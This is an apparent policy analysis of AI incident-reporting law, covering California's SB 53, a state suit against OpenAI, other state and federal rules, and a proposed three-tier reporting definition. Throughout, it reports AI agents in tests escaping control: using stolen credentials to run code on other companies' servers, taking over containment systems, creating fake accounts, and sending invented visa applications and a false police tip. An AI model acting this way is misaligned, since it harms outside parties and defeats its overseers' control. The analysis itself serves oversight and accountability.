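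SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A statement does not violate this rule if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

The act protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe they are disclosing either a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues over retaliation must show by a preponderance of the evidence that the disclosure contributed to it. The developer must then meet a higher standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons even without the disclosure.

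For example, an engineer might tell the Attorney General that her employer hid a critical safety incident, and lose her job a month later. She could cite the timing and an angry email from her manager as evidence of retaliation. If the company says that it was already cutting her team, showing that this is slightly more likely than not would not be enough. The state gives employees this advantage because it relies on them to reveal incidents that a developer has decided not to report.

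### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The claims in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rest on two much older laws. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its nuisance law lets public officials act against conditions that endanger or obstruct the public. His announcement of the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

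Neither law requires the state to prove a critical safety incident. OpenAI might argue that the legislature chose which AI incidents to regulate and deliberately left this kind out. That argument is difficult to make because SB 53's duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies.

The state has several possible grounds, each with its own elements.

| Ground | What the state would have to prove | Likely difficulty |
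|---|---|---|
| Unlawful practice | OpenAI broke some other law in the course of its business | Computer crime laws generally require someone to act knowingly, and OpenAI did not intend the attack |
| Unfair practice | Under one common test, the harm to the public outweighed the usefulness of the practice | OpenAI can argue that testing dangerous abilities makes released models safer |
| Fraudulent practice | OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were likely to mislead the public | The state has to match particular statements with what OpenAI was doing at the time |
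| Public nuisance | OpenAI's conduct interfered substantially and unreasonably with a right that many people share | Hugging Face is one company, so the state has to show a wider danger |

The ordinary civil standard, a preponderance of the evidence, should apply to all of them. The state can seek penalties or an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law without showing that anyone lost money.

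The deception claim looks the most promising. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. The state can test this claim by comparing OpenAI's assurances with its internal records. The claim also avoids the good-faith exception in SB 53, since a practice can mislead the public even if the company believed what it said.

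The complaint's central allegation about the attack is that it was "entirely foreseeable". The warnings that OpenAI's staff received between late May and early July 2026 support this, as does the company's admission that it should have responded earlier to some of them. Foreseeability would help the state show that the tests were unreasonable, but it would not by itself prove that they endangered the general public.

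The state relies partly on its allegation that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is far more than the public knew about, but the figure is hard to interpret. SB 53 does not define loss of control, so OpenAI may have counted anything from a break-in at another company to an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website. Without the total number of test runs, readers also cannot tell how often OpenAI loses control. Each incident would qualify under SB 53's loss-of-control category only if it caused a death or an injury.

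### The dispute over evidence

The Attorney General had served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI by early October, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says it received publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

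OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation it commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and its new disclosure framework. It also said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

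The last point has some merit as a complaint about fairness, since Anthropic's models also broke into other companies' systems. But it is a weak legal defence, because one company's unsafe tests do not excuse another's. It may even help the state, because OpenAI could hardly call the July attack unforeseeable if the whole industry knew that agents sometimes escape.

The published reports do not settle the dispute over the subpoena, because they mainly cover one attack and incidents that OpenAI chose to describe, while the state wants to know about the rest. OpenAI may have good reasons for some redactions, such as protecting companies whose systems are still vulnerable, but a judge could address this by letting the state see the records under a confidentiality order. If OpenAI has a list of more than 80 incidents and still refuses to produce the details, a court could reasonably infer that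 the details would not help its defence.

If a reporting law had covered loss of control without injury, the state would have received a report of each of these cases within a fixed number of days and would not have needed a subpoena to learn that they existed.

### What the state could win

The Attorney General is asking for an injunction, the return of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control, or $2.5 billion if it counted each of one million Californians who saw a misleading statement.

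The injunction may matter more, because a court could, for instance, order OpenAI to keep certain tests offline or to let an outsider check its containment. California would then have used a lawsuit to impose on one company a safety standard that SB 53 does not impose on anyone.

Other plaintiffs are using the same statute. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for four advocacy groups, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. It lists further incidents, including an attempt to hack a university library and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. It also quotes the companies' leaders, such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the risk that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%.

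These groups have a harder case than the state because private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they themselves lost money or property. Forecasts of disaster are also weaker evidence than the warnings in the state's case, because they show that the companies consider AI dangerous in general but not that any of them knew a particular test was unsafe.

Attorneys general elsewhere had already jointly demanded information from OpenAI. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition argued that OpenAI had failed to test its technology responsibly. The announcement says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but the company never put it on the market, so a claim that depended on its release would be vulnerable.

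### New York and Illinois

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Both take effect at the start of 2027.

New York's law differs from California's mainly in requiring faster reports. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If a developer discovers an incident at noon on 4 January 2027 and both states' definitions cover it, the New York report is due by noon on 7 January and the California report by 19 January.

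A shorter deadline helps only if the event is reportable. Lost Coast Outpost reports that both New York and Illinois used SB 53 as a blueprint. The main gap in SB 53 is its requirement of death or injury, and both states have the same gap to the extent that they copied that requirement.

The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also went further than SB 53 because, as Americans for Responsible Innovation point out, it required "reasonable" safety protocols. Under such a rule, a developer could not defend itself by showing that it had followed its own weak framework. The state would have to prove what a reasonable developer would have done, which usually requires expert evidence. But the German wiki and the three break-ins in Anthropic's tests would be relevant to what developers should have expected.

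Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors are most useful for incidents that a company decided not to report, because the state has no report to check. For example, an auditor with access to the records of the Hugging Face attack could ask why OpenAI thought that the disguised commands did not qualify as deception. An annual audit would come too late to stop an attack in progress, and it depends on the developer keeping a record of its decision not to report.

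### Assembly Bill 1

Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1 in December 2026, on the first day of California's new legislative session. According to Lost Coast Outpost, the bill would lower the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. It would also require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, and would let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. Legislators can start work on it in January.

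The bill's lower threshold has attracted the most attention. It would matter if an agent disabled one hospital's systems and a single patient died, but it would have made no difference in the Hugging Face attack, because nobody was hurt. The disclosure rule, rather than the threshold, would close the gap that the 2026 incidents exposed.

Lowering the threshold to one would also change what developers have to plan for. Their frameworks must address catastrophic risks, which would then include events on the scale of a car accident. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could probably foresee that some agent would escape its user's control and contribute to one serious injury. Developers might then give less attention to mass casualties in their frameworks. The legislature could avoid this by keeping the current definition for frameworks and setting a separate, lower threshold for reports.

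The agency should need stronger evidence to order a shutdown than a developer needs to file a report. But if it had to prove that a model would cause a catastrophe, it could rarely act in time. A temporary order based on strong suspicion, followed quickly by a court hearing, would be a reasonable compromise.

Wiener supports amending his own law to cover more companies, which is one of the bill's main changes. Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, now favours stronger rules as well. His administration's November recommendations included baseline safety standards and a "kill switch" for models, both of which were in the vetoed bill. He has defended the veto as "the right decision at the time".

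### Federal demands, guidance and proposals

Congress has passed no equivalent of SB 53. In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its agents had filed visa applications, the White House demanded that AI companies disclose such incidents immediately. Curi, Caputo and Fried called this a reporting mandate, but the demand does not have the force of a statute. The government could penalise a company for staying silent only if a law or contract already required it to report. A company that answers falsely takes a greater risk than one that stays silent, because knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime.

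A company may comply with the demand anyway, especially if it sells to the government or wants its goodwill, so the demand is useful while relations are good. It is less dependable in a serious case, when the company has the most to lose from disclosure and a court may have to decide whether the company was required to disclose.

Federal guidance is similarly limited. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA publish recommended practices, but private companies are generally free to ignore them. SB 53 could make some federal guidance enforceable, though only against developers that opt in. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A developer can then choose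 to follow the federal document instead, but it violates California law if it fails to meet those standards.

A federal statute would need clearer terms than the proposals so far. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises one proposed framework for basing several provisions on "severe risk" without defining the term. The institute adds that there is no agreed way to evaluate loss of control, and that the framework would leave the method to a federal centre working with the companies it measures. It cites CIRCIA, the cyber reporting law for critical infrastructure, as a precedent because the law still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it.

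That delay is another reason to put observable triggers in the statute itself. An agency could add less obvious cases later.

Congress could also make matters worse by adopting SB 53's definition of an incident in a national law and barring states from going further. Assembly Bill 1 then could not close the gap, even in California. The federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

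## What the regimes share and how they could apply to AI

Legislatures that want a better definition of an AI incident can borrow from older safety rules. The table compares the main ones with the AI laws now in force.

| Regime | What triggers a report | Must harm have occurred? | Required link to the product | Who reports | Deadline | Who investigates | Burden when the authority acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
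| Chemicals (U.S.) | Information suggesting a substantial risk | No | Reasonable support | Maker, processor or distributor | Immediately | EPA | OSHA has to prove a significant risk to set a workplace limit |
| Medical devices (U.S.) | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it recurred | No | The device may have contributed | Manufacturer | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent | Manufacturer, then FDA | The maker of a high-risk device before approval, normally FDA afterwards |
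| Automated cars (U.S.) | Crash with a listed outcome and the system recently engaged | Yes, but minor damage can be enough | None | Vehicle or software company | 5 days, or the 15th of the next month | NHTSA | Government has to prove a significant number of failures, manufacturer has to prove gross abuse |
| Aviation (U.S.) | Accident or listed event | No | None | Aircraft operator | Immediately | NTSB | Nobody, because the NTSB cannot penalise |
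| Nuclear power (U.S.) | Emergency, or certain shutdowns and safety faults | No | None | Plant operator | 1, 4 or 8 hours | NRC | NRC has to find a large release and large damage before it eases victims' claims |
| Personal data (EU) | Breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | No | None | Controller | 72 hours | Data protection authority | Controller has to justify not reporting and, in damages claims, prove adequate security |
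| Investor disclosure (U.S.) | Cyber incident that the company judges material | Not expressly | None | Public company | 4 business days after that judgement | SEC | SEC |
| Injury claims (U.S. vaccines, EU products) | No reporting duty; the injured person files a claim | Yes | Presumed from simpler facts | Injured person | None for reports | Special master or court | Defendant has to rebut the presumption |
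| High-risk AI (EU) | One of four listed harms | Yes | Reasonable likelihood, or suspicion after a death | Provider | 2, 10 or 15 days | Provider and national authority | Authority |
| General-purpose AI (EU) | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code of Practice | Yes, though a break-in is enough under the Code | Reasonable likelihood | Provider | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | Provider and AI Office | Commission |
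| Frontier AI (California) | Critical safety incident | Yes, in three of four categories | The event has to result in harm or demonstrate increased catastrophic risk | Frontier developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Attorney General | Attorney General |

None of the older safety rules requires a company to prove a cause before it reports. The rules for cars, aircraft and reactors mostly rely on observable facts. The rules for chemicals and devices require only a reasonable suspicion of a link to the product.

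California's law is the exception. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) object that a developer often cannot tell whether an event involved deception or increased the risk to the public until someone has investigated it, even though reports are meant to produce that information. They add that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), Illinois will also have New York's 72-hour deadline.

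Aviation, nuclear and device rules cover near misses. The car rule does not, but its harm threshold is very low. A robotaxi that does $1,500 of damage to a parked car appears in a report the following month. By contrast, California officials concluded that AI agents running code on 41 of another company's servers did not have to be reported.

Deadlines range from an hour to 30 days, depending mostly on how soon the authority might need to act. Nuclear regulators may have to prepare an evacuation, while device regulators are usually looking for a pattern across many reports. None of the safety deadlines lets a company wait until it has finished its investigation, and a recent AI case illustrates why. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI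 apologised and acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

The authority normally has the burden of proof when it wants to restrict a product or fine a company. The main exceptions are that companies seeking permission to sell a new medicine and organisations that hold personal data bear the burden themselves. AI laws mostly follow the general rule, although a developer that does not follow the EU's Code of Practice has to show that it complies in another adequate way.

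### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe a reporting system by seven design choices. The table shows these choices for two very different systems.

| Design choice | Options | Pilots' reports to NASA | Device makers' reports to FDA |
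|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Companies, employees, users or others, to a regulator or another body | Employees, to an agency that cannot punish them | Companies, to their regulator |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety |
| Closeness to harm | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm event | Mostly hazards and near misses | Near misses and harm events |
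| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | NASA removes it | The report names the company |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or penalties | Public database | Public database, audits and penalties |

The choices in each system suit its goal, and Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both goals may need two systems.

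NASA's system has been hard to copy. NASA also runs a version for railways, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI, because AI developers compete intensely and have almost no unions like those that help run other aviation programmes.

The evidence for mandatory reporting is better. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari which found that duties to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Unlike the 2011 research on warnings to individuals, Kesari's study suggests that telling an authority can itself reduce harm, although it also measures complaints rather than thefts.

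Kesari also studied states that exempted breaches of encrypted data from reporting, which let companies leave thefts unreported even when the thief had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. The exemption for research and testing in the EU's AI Act carries a similar risk, because an agent can do as much damage during a test as after release.

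CSET also favours more than one reporting system. It found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. CSET proposes common minimum requirements for three types of report: mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and citizen reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. In 2026 a mandatory report could have come from OpenAI, a voluntary one from an employee who saw the agents' message board in May, and a citizen report from the researchers who found the agents' posts on the German wiki.

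But members of the public are unlikely to go to a regulator. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, consumers who reported a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency only 10%. A company that sells access to an AI agent should therefore have to pass on any complaint that describes a reportable event.

Reporting to several systems can also become a burden. Wei and Heim count at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements from 22 U.S. federal agencies, some of them duplicates. One solution is a single point of contact, such as the Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of oil spills, rail accidents and other emergencies and forwards them to the right agency.

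### Proposals for wider reporting

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, published a policy brief in September 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* makes seven recommendations, most of which have a precedent in an older industry:

1. Require reports of near misses, as aviation does.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The car rule, for example, covers prototypes.
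3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, like those of the NTSB.
4. Require more reliable ways to identify which agent acted.
5. Specify which data developers have to preserve, as the rules do for aircraft operators.
6. Test safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports, like the protection for pilots.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

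The fourth recommendation deals with identifying whose AI system was involved in an incident. This is rarely a problem in aviation, because an aircraft has a registration number and usually leaves wreckage. Hugging Face detected the attack but did not know whose agents were responsible, so it could not ask their developer to stop them. The seventh recommendation would fill a gap in the EU's rules, which according to GovAI do not require developers to routinely share what they learn from an incident.

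U.S. agencies have already written an incident definition that includes events without outside harm. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a control incident as an event in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits or human oversight their operator imposed. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.) A near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The visa applications look a lot like a control incident, as Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

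The guidance is voluntary, and a legislature would need to change its definition before using it as a reporting threshold. Under the definition, an action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. A developer that finds its agent on a third party's server might need weeks to rule out a hidden instruction on a web page the agent had read. A law should require the developer to report the action first and leave the question of whether anyone directed it to the investigation.

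The industry prefers a narrower reporting duty. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The Forum argues that mandatory reports should be limited to precisely defined incidents, and that voluntary sharing is generally better for near misses. It warns that broad definitions would produce so many reports that authorities could miss the serious ones.

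The warning about volume is reasonable. If one developer's agents commit 100 minor breaches a day, such as opening a file outside their task, reporting each one separately would produce 36,500 reports a year. NHTSA's staff need 15 minutes for most crash reports. At that rate, reading the developer's reports would take about 9,100 hours a year, the work of roughly five full-time employees. But the developer could cover the same events in 12 monthly summaries. Arnold and Llerena likewise suggest periodic and aggregated reports for events that do not need a quick response.

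Voluntary sharing also has a weak record so far. The Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum credits the agreement with concrete safety improvements. Yet Anthropic searched its test records for break-ins only after OpenAI had publicly announced the Hugging Face attack. The companies may have exchanged useful warnings in private, but an authority could not rely on them without seeing them.

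The Forum also worries that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. A law can avoid this by starting the reporting deadline when a company learns of the event, so that sharing neither creates the duty nor removes it.

Matias and Zhang (2026) think that even GovAI's focus on frontier developers is too narrow. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, they argue that thresholds based on training compute cannot account for AI agents, and that autonomy, tool use and where an agent operates are better measures of risk. Their main example comes from the University of Toronto, where researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. California's threshold of 10^26 operations would exclude a small model of this kind, however dangerous the worm was.

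When people run an open model on their own machines, its developer usually cannot see what the model does. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to extend along the whole supply chain, including businesses that build or run agents. A criminal who releases a worm will not report it, so hosting companies and victims also need an easy way to report. The division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users is still unsettled, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists it as future work.

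Extending mandatory reporting to every small business that uses an agent would again produce too many reports. A reasonable compromise is to require reports from organisations that run or host agents on a large scale and give everyone else a short voluntary form.

### Confidentiality and self-incrimination

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Hoefer notes that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use the same details to prove what the company knew and when. In the United States, companies have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, so any protection has to come from the reporting law. Such protection might make companies more willing to report. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery.

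IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting system. If reporting the attack also gave OpenAI immunity for it, Hugging Face would lose its claim. A narrower rule would stop plaintiffs from using the company's own analysis in the report but let them obtain the logs and other underlying facts, much as American courts treat the NTSB's work. The rule should protect only prompt and honest reports, and IAPS suggests penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

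Trade secrets are a better reason to restrict publication than to restrict reporting. An authority can read the full report and publish a version that omits details such as a flaw other companies have not yet fixed. Wei and Heim distinguish between information about security flaws, which attackers can exploit, and information about safety hazards, which other developers need to learn from. An incident like the Hugging Face attack involves both kinds of information, so someone has to separate them.

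Confidentiality rules can also keep reports from the people who could use them. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of developers' assessments of internal use. A state agency may receive evidence of a national security risk but lack both the expertise to judge it and permission to send it to someone who can.

### Agencies without staff and companies that do not look

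A shortage of experts is a problem even when reports can circulate freely. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about a proposed federal framework that would require a government centre to evaluate each model before release. Developers could release the model anyway if the centre missed its deadline, so the requirement would work only if the centre had enough staff to finish on time. Reporting depends less on staffing, because a report can still serve as evidence if nobody reads it for months, but an unread report will not stop an attack in the meantime. An agency with few specialists should therefore ask for facts that non-specialists can sort, and save its experts for a small number of investigations.

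The hardest objection to answer is that reporting rules can favour companies that put less effort into finding incidents. A company that searches its records, as Anthropic did, can look more dangerous than one that never does, a problem that also arises with crashes of automated cars. Arnold and Llerena describe the same incentive for risk assessments: if only an assessment can trigger a report, and no rule sets how thorough it must be, a company benefits from doing a poor one.

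The false homicide tip from one of Anthropic's agents shows how late detection can delay reporting. According to Hoefer, the agent sent the tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard from Anthropic in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months, most of which passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

A reporting law therefore needs a duty to search, like the one Consumer Reports proposed for carmakers. Companies could report how many agent runs they had, how many they checked and how long they took to detect each incident. A regulator could then see that one company found three incidents in 140,000 checked runs, while another found none but had checked only 500. Auditors would have to test some of these figures. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that California's law has no systematic way to verify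 compliance and relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

The duty to report also has to cover outside testers. Fischer and Presta describe a test run by an outside laboratory in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies. Google told the public nearly two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. If both the laboratory and the developer have to report, neither can assume the other has done so.

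### An illustrative definition with three tiers

The following illustrative definition does not come from any of the proposals above. It requires more evidence at each higher tier because mistakes there have more serious consequences.

| Tier | What is needed | Who has to establish it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Report | A listed event, with no finding on cause or harm | The organisation running the agent, from its records | A notice within five days of discovery, or an entry in a monthly summary |
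| 2. Investigate | Reasonable suspicion that the agent contributed to harm, or that similar behaviour could cause serious harm | An independent investigator has to state the grounds; the organisation has to produce its evidence | Findings on the cause and safety recommendations, but no penalty |
| 3. Penalise | Proof that an organisation broke a specific legal duty | The authority, by a preponderance of the evidence | A fine or a lasting order |

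The first tier applies when an agent does any of the following:

- uses a password or key that nobody issued to it or its user;
- runs code on a machine that its operator and user do not own, rent or have permission to use;
- opens an account on an outside service under an invented identity;
- sends an invented application, report or tip to a public body;
- gets around a block on its network access, or takes control of a system meant to contain or monitor it.

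The five-day notice covers events that affect someone outside the organisation, or in which an agent takes control of a system meant to contain or monitor it. All other events go into the monthly summary. The organisation describes what the agent did and what its instructions were, but does not have to decide whether the model, a user or an attacker was to blame.

At the second tier, the organisation has to produce the logs, the model and a copy of the test environment, and explain anything missing. If it has destroyed records it had a duty to keep, a court at the third tier should presume that the records would have supported the authority's case, unless the organisation proves otherwise.

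At the third tier, the authority has to prove harm only if the duty itself depends on harm. Otherwise, a failure to report or to contain an agent is enough. A victim seeking compensation still has to prove a loss and its cause, or rely on a presumption in another law.

The next table applies the definition to the four incidents of 2026 and to one invented, trivial event.

| Event | Report? | Investigate? | What the authority would have to prove for a penalty |
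|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's servers | Within five days: they used stolen credentials and ran code on outside machines | Yes: they took private code and credentials | That OpenAI broke a duty to contain its agents, for example by restarting the test on 7 July despite the warnings |
| Claude enters three companies' systems | Within five days, for the same reasons | Yes: it took credentials and reached live data | Whether Anthropic or its supplier Irregular had to make sure the test was offline, and that it failed to |
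| Anthropic's agents file visa applications | Within five days: they sent invented applications to a public body | Probably: there was no known harm, but it happened repeatedly | That Anthropic knew or should have known about the May application in time to prevent those in August |
| Claude attacks a software project in the UK institute's test | Within five days, by the institute: Claude created fake accounts | Yes: the behaviour recurred in replays | That the institute broke a duty by allowing internet access without adequate limits |
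| An office agent opens the canteen menu with a colleague's saved password | In the monthly summary | No | Nothing, because no penalty is in question |

The definition would also have required a notice about OpenAI's server takeover, with the notice due just before the attack on Hugging Face. An authority might not have reacted in time, but having to describe the takeover to an outsider at about the time it was restarting the test might have made OpenAI more cautious.

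The visa applications are the hardest case at the second tier. If the investigator describes the behaviour as filing incomplete visa forms, it is hard to see how repeating it could cause serious harm. The possible harm is much greater if the investigator describes it as acting on a live government website after a practice version fails to load. The wider description seems better here, because agents from the same company had also sent the police a false tip. But an investigator could make almost any event look dangerous by describing it broadly enough, so the law should require evidence that the wider pattern exists.

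All four incidents would probably be investigated, so the second tier might not be selective enough. But these incidents became known partly because they were serious. An investigator with a larger and more ordinary set of reports could rank them by how many safeguards remained, as Hong Kong's air accident investigators do.

Under the low threshold, the employer or its software supplier has to detect and count even events like the canteen menu case, which nobody will ever investigate. Automatic monitoring could do this with little effort, and the count has some use. If an agent used other people's passwords 40 times in one month and 4,000 times in the next, the authority would have a reason to ask what had changed.

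The list also omits some serious harms, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's suicide, which involves no stolen password or code run on someone's machine. Such cases need a separate trigger, such as the device rule's test of whether a product may have contributed to a death. Other gaps will appear as agents gain new abilities. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving an agency narrow authority to revise what companies must report. The agency could then add new events and remove those that are no longer informative without waiting for another statute.
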